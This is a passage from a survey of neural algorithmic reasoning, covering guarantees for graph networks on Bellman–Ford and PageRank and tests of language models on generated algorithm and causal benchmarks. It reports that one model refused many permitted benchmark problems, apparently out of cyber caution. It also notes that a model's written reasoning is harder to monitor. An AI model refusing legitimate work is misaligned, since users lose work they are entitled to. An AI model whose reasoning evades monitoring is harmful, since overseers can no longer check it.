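where $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. This equals one step of Bellman–Ford if $c\,a_1 = c\,a_2 = 1$ and $c\,b_1 + b_2 = 0$. Eight paths of one or two edges, with suitably chosen lengths, force the parameters close to these values. If every node on those paths has an error below $\varepsilon/20$, the error for a distance $x$ on any graph is at most $\varepsilon(x + 1)$.

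A larger network has many more ways to fit the same graphs, including ones that fail elsewhere. The main theorem therefore adds a cost for every parameter that is not zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of nonzero parameters}).$$

Nerem and colleagues consider a network with $L$ message-passing layers, each containing small networks of $m$ layers. They construct a training set, mostly of short paths, on which no such network can be accurate with fewer than $mL + mK + K$ nonzero parameters. Implementing $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford takes exactly that many. For two steps with $L = m = 2$, the minimum is 10, the size of the circuit that *MINAR* found in its trained network. Each extra nonzero parameter adds $\eta$ to the loss, so a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon < \eta$ of the minimum cannot use a shortcut that needs even one more. The training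 graphs then fix the remaining parameters closely enough that every $K$-step distance, on a graph of any size, has a relative error of at most $M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. A count of nonzero parameters provides no useful gradient for training, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead and added a few extra paths to help training. In their experiment with two layers and two steps, the network reached a loss that met the theorem's conditions. Its average relative error on new graphs was 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. Because the minimum loss is known, anyone can check after training whether a network's loss meets the conditions.

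Longer paths require running the network repeatedly. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, three consecutive passes gave an error of 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it. The guarantee also covers distances, not the predecessor pointers that CLRS-30 scores. If two routes have almost the same length, a small error in the distances can still make the network choose the wrong one.

### Which algorithms a finite training set can determine

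*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou et al., 2026) extends this kind of guarantee beyond Bellman–Ford. Its general theorem requires a distance between inputs under which the algorithm is Lipschitz, meaning that moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the correct answer by at most $Br$ for some fixed constant $B$. The theorem also requires that, for any $r$, some finite training set has an example within $r$ of every possible input, including graphs of any size.

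For an input $x$, let $x_i$ be the nearest training example, $f$ the network and $A$ the algorithm. Then

$$|f(x) - A(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - A(x_i)| + |A(x_i) - A(x)|.$$

If the network also has constant $B$, the first and last terms are at most $Br$ each, and the middle term is the training error on $x_i$. The loss therefore adds a penalty to the average error whenever a computable bound on the network's constant exceeds $B$. The average must be very small because all the error could fall on one of the $N$ training examples, whose error would then be $N$ times the average.

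The theorem covers a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, spanning trees and several problems that dynamic programming solves, including the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. For knapsack, the guarantee holds for any weight limit if the number of items is bounded. PageRank, which scores the nodes of a network by the scores of their neighbors, suits the theorem especially well because stopping after $K$ steps leaves an error of at most $\xi^K$ on graphs of every size, where $\xi$ is the damping factor. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01.

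The conditions also explain why some networks fall outside the theorem. A network that sums its neighbors' messages can compute a node's degree. Every node in a complete graph of n nodes has degree n − 1, so degrees have no upper limit and no finite training set comes close to all of them. Averages, minimums and maximums avoid this problem. The flooding experiments fit this explanation, since networks with sums failed more often than those with averages, but the theorem does not show that a network with sums must fail.

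Other tasks are impossible for the standard design regardless of the training data. Without a mark on the source node, it cannot compute shortest-path distances, and it cannot compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree. In experiments on 64-node graphs, a network without the mark had a test error of 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for a network with it.

The general theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but gives no practical way to build it. For $K$ steps of Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues construct one with only $K+1$ paths. They replace the count of nonzero parameters with a weighted sum of their absolute values, so gradient descent can minimize the loss directly. If the loss is within $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of its minimum, the network computes each $K$-step distance $x$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon(x+1)$. This guarantee requires the network to have exactly $K$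 layers, and both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$.

Again, the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum. In experiments with two and three steps, gradient descent worked well, and the error with the new penalty stayed near 0.0033 from 64 to 1,024 nodes. Penalizing squared parameters instead gave average errors between 0.013 and 0.037 and made training less stable. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a guarantee of the same form for an approximation method that chooses where to open facilities at low cost, so such guarantees can also cover algorithms that are not exact.

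### Training on the instructions themselves

Neither of the shortest-path theorems covers the training process. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) does, but each of its training examples is one instruction for a single node rather than a graph. The instructions have the form "if these bits have this pattern, output those bits". After training, every node of a graph applies the learned instructions, rounds the result to zeros and ones, and exchanges messages with its neighbors.

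The messages must not overwrite each other when a node adds them up. Each node therefore writes into an assigned slot, and any two nodes within two edges of each other need different slots. If no node has more than $D$ neighbors, at most $D + D(D-1) = D^2$ other nodes lie within two edges of any given node, so $D^2 + 1$ slots are enough.

The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which gives a formula for what gradient descent produces in an infinitely wide network. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues use this formula to show that training on the instructions with ordinary squared error is enough, without any penalty. The average of a large enough ensemble of such networks then executes the algorithm without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of instructions grows in proportion to $l \cdot D^2$ for Bellman–Ford and $l \cdot D^3$ for breadth-first and depth-first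 search, where $l$ is the number of bits per stored value. These three algorithms also need a distinct number for every node, which limits the graph to $2^l - 1$ nodes.

Practical networks have finite width, and training the ensembles takes a lot of compute. The researchers had enough to train only message flooding, in which every node passes a message on until the whole graph has it. Even for this algorithm, the calculated ensemble size reached the thousands with fewer than ten bits or neighbors. The size grows with the fourth power of the maximum degree $D$, so doubling $D$ multiplies it by about 16. In tests on all trees with seven nodes, ensembles smaller than the theory requires were perfectly accurate.

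The training set here is essentially the algorithm, broken down into instructions. The method is therefore close to neural compilation, except that the weights are learned from those instructions instead of set by hand. It shows that gradient descent can recover an exact procedure from its parts, but not that it would learn the procedure from solved examples.

A general theorem in the same paper extends the guarantee to any algorithm in which nodes work only with messages from their neighbors, provided that degree, memory and the number of rounds are bounded. But the theorem doesn't directly provide the training instructions for a new algorithm, so someone still has to write them.

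### When a guarantee can replace a test score

If a trained network satisfies one of these guarantees, a high benchmark score adds little evidence. It matters more whether the network meets the guarantee's conditions and whether the inputs stay within them. For example, a guarantee for two steps of Bellman–Ford does not cover a road map with 63 roads on its longest route, unless one runs the network repeatedly and accounts for the growing error.

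For most of CLRS-30, no trained network has such a guarantee. Some tasks don't yet have a network accurate enough to be worth certifying. G-ForgetNet scores only 12.45% on Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching and 6.30% on quickselect, which finds an element of a given rank. It scores 99.43% on bridges, but this was measured on the benchmark's usual random graphs, so a test like the twin graphs is still needed to tell whether the network checks for cycles.

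## Language models on generated algorithm tests

The networks described so far learned from examples that researchers generated for one purpose. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, but researchers often test it on problems from a generator. If the model's training text includes examples from that generator, the model could learn the generator's regularities, as a graph network does.

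### The benchmark as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024) turned the trajectories of CLRS-30 into text. For insertion sort, the model reads the list 5 2 4 3 1, then writes the list after each insertion and finally the sorted list. To keep the text short, the trace shows only the variable that becomes the answer, which can leave out information the algorithm needs. For example, if the list is already sorted, every line of the trace is identical, so the model has to keep count of the lines.

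An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. The test problems are new each time, which guards against memorized answers, but a model can still exploit regularities in how the problems are generated, because these recur in every new sample.

Markeeva and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on all thirty tasks. They reported that it barely extrapolated beyond its training sizes, whereas graph networks trained on many tasks had worked on inputs four times larger than those in training. They suspect that the language model is at a disadvantage because it writes its answer one token at a time, while a graph network can produce all parts of the answer at once. These results are from 2024 and concern a small model, so they are a poor guide to current models.

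In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained small transformers with an additional loss that makes the internal vectors encode the algorithm's exact state after each step, much as hints do. In a single training run on eight algorithms from the text benchmark, the model got 20.7% of answers right at 16 nodes, 0.9% at 32 and 0.3% at 64. Without the state loss, it got 16.8% right at 16 nodes. Mohsenvand's single graph network for all thirty tasks scores 100% on breadth-first search at 64 nodes, though that score counts correct nodes rather than fully correct answers.

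Longer answers explain part of the fall in accuracy. If errors were independent, getting 20.7% of 16-element answers right would correspond to about 91% accuracy per element, which would still give about 4% correct answers at 32 elements. But a model that fails on four out of five problems of the training size has not learned a rule that works even at that size, so its failure on larger inputs is not evidence of a shortcut.

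The main experiments in *ORION* used puzzles about folding paper and shifting the rows and columns of a grid. The models trained on puzzles with one to four operations, and the table gives the share of exact answers on puzzles with five to eight. RoPE (rotary position embedding) encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions.

| Training | Folding | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 2.1% | 9.3% |
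| Absolute positions and exact states | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| RoPE | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| RoPE and exact states | 66.7% | 59.8% |

In their abstract, Gokul and Meher credit the exact states with the improvement on longer runs, but RoPE accounts for nearly all of it. The states helped more in the largest model (26 million parameters), adding 8.2 points and improving all five runs. Gokul and Meher also report that training on scrambled states did not help, but those control models scored about the same as models without RoPE. Even the control that only trained for longer scored 5.0% on the hardest grid test, compared with 22.4% for RoPE alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the states have to be exact.

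### A causal-reasoning benchmark

The most detailed study of the regularities a generator introduces into language-model tests is *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026). It covers CLADDER, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and may ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues examined the program's code and found several ways to answer the questions without causal reasoning.

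For many questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. This method is correct if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, but it also works on questions with as many as seven probabilities. In questions about collider bias, where two causes share an effect, the program always gives "no" as the answer to "does X affect Y" and "yes" to the negated version. It also prints a correlation that doesn't affect the answer.

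Clarke and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict the answers by training a random forest, a simple classifier made of decision trees, on features like the first two probabilities and the presence of certain words. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, including all those on collider bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5% when allowed to reason before answering.

They then removed the background conditions, the causal structure or both from the questions, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The probabilities in a question may hint at the structure, so this alone is not strong evidence of a shortcut. They also removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, after which no correct method can find the answer. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, which is stronger evidence. The collider questions explain at most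 about 2 of those points, because they make up only 4% of the test. General knowledge may explain more, because causes in the standard stories tend to work in a consistent direction.

Finally, they tested the models on CounterBench, a benchmark of causal questions with abstract variable names. The frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while guessing would score 50%. Their scores were 29 to 44 points lower than on CLADDER.

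Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER data in training and learned its patterns. Some of their evidence is hard to reconcile with this. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and small language models that they trained on CLADDER rose from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. If the frontier models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored above chance too. All the GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored within four points of each other, so the one-word prompt or some other feature of the test may have limited their scores.

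Memorizing questions probably has little effect on the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four published sets, although some new questions may match old ones. One of the published sets reverses the usual direction of the causes, so GPT-5.5 cannot be relying on the stories alone when the numbers are present. The study gives good reason to doubt that a high CLADDER score shows causal reasoning, but it does not show what the models do instead.

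### Problems written by experts

Problems written by people avoid a generator's regularities. Competitive programmers wrote the more than 3,000 new problems in *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which cover 27 algorithms. The prompt names the algorithm to use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best 2025 model on brute-force search and recursion problems, solved 92% of them but only 49% of those that need dynamic programming or related methods.

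This difference is between algorithms, not between inputs to the same algorithm, so it does not indicate a shortcut. Sun and colleagues found that models often set up the right procedure but switched to another halfway through. They attribute this to training that discourages the predictable symbols a long table of values requires, but their evidence is a correlation. The limit of 32,000 tokens per answer may also have lowered scores on the longest calculations.

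### Long runs with and without tools

Current models can carry out searches on graphs far larger than those in CLRS-30. In GraphWalks, a model receives a graph in its prompt and must list the nodes that a breadth-first search reaches at a given depth. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 with prompts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. F1 includes credit for partly correct answers, so these scores do not measure how often the whole answer was right.

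Keeping track of a changing state is harder. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read a long series of actions in a database, program or game and predict the exact result of the next one. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57% right, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.35%, but it refused 675 of the 1,632 problems, apparently because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and got about 45% of the others right. All 20 models did worse when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns back.

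*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four somewhat older models on simulating 116 random Turing machines, one step per turn. The rules were in the prompt, and each run ended at the first mistake. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an accuracy below 25% from 60 steps on. An error rate of one step in 40 would be enough to cause this, since $0.975^{60} \approx 0.22$.

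A model can do much better if it keeps a written record of its steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. Tools did the arithmetic, while the model kept track of four numbers across 196 dependent calls. At 99% accuracy per call, it would finish correctly 14% of the time. It was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which corresponds to about one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs stopped early or got stuck in loops. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, the success rate fell sharply.

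GPT-6 Astra's performance similarly depends on memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the system preserved its reasoning between requests.

These limits don't apply to a model that can run code. It can write a breadth-first search, run it on a graph of any practical size and return an exact answer. Current models can easily write textbook algorithms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 88.0% on a much harder task, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Markeeva and colleagues switched off tools because a model could otherwise write and run the textbook's algorithms, which are widely available on GitHub.

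### Four causes of a lower score

A language model's score can fall under changed inputs for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a regularity of the generator | Change the structure of new problems, but not their length or wording | The score falls even on short problems |
| The model saw the test items in training | Generate new items with the same program and settings | The score falls on new items only |
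| Errors accumulate over many steps | Vary the number of steps on similar problems | The score falls steadily with the number of steps |
| The model ran code before and now has to trace the steps | Give the same problems with and without a code tool | The score falls only without the tool |

For the first test, researchers could write the twin graphs from the bridge experiment as short lists of edges and give them to a model that has no access to tools. The second test works because new items from the same generator share its regularities, but their answers are not ones the model has memorized.

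Longer runs often lead to more complicated states, so a falling score may be due more to the states than to the number of steps. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) separates the two by skipping the early steps and starting the model in the state they would have produced. Accuracy improved although the starting state was more complex, so complexity alone could not explain the decline. A poor plan could also lower the score. *LEAD* (2026) rules this out by giving the solution strategy in the prompt.

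Pai and Xian compared every call with a correct run to find the first error. The model most often went wrong when it had to rotate the four numbers. In seven long runs, however, it skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Independent errors would not keep happening at the same place, so this looks like a systematic fault, which the final score alone would not have shown.

### Where the comparison with graph networks breaks down

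Researchers know a graph network's training distribution exactly and can prove that it contains almost no trees or hardly any difficult bridges. They also know the training distributions of the small transformers trained on connectivity and of BERT trained on SimpleLogic. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial language model can check what its training text contained, so researchers often cannot establish that a kind of input was missing.

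A CLRS-30 network also runs a fixed processor for a number of steps that the researchers set, whereas a language model can use another algorithm, write a program or stop before finishing. If it fails to trace insertion sort but sorts the list with code, it has solved the problem without executing the steps itself. Whether that counts as success depends on what the test is meant to measure.

A language model's written steps resemble hints, but they may not show the whole computation. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. A correct written trace is therefore weaker evidence of faithful execution than the circuit that *MINAR* found in a small network.
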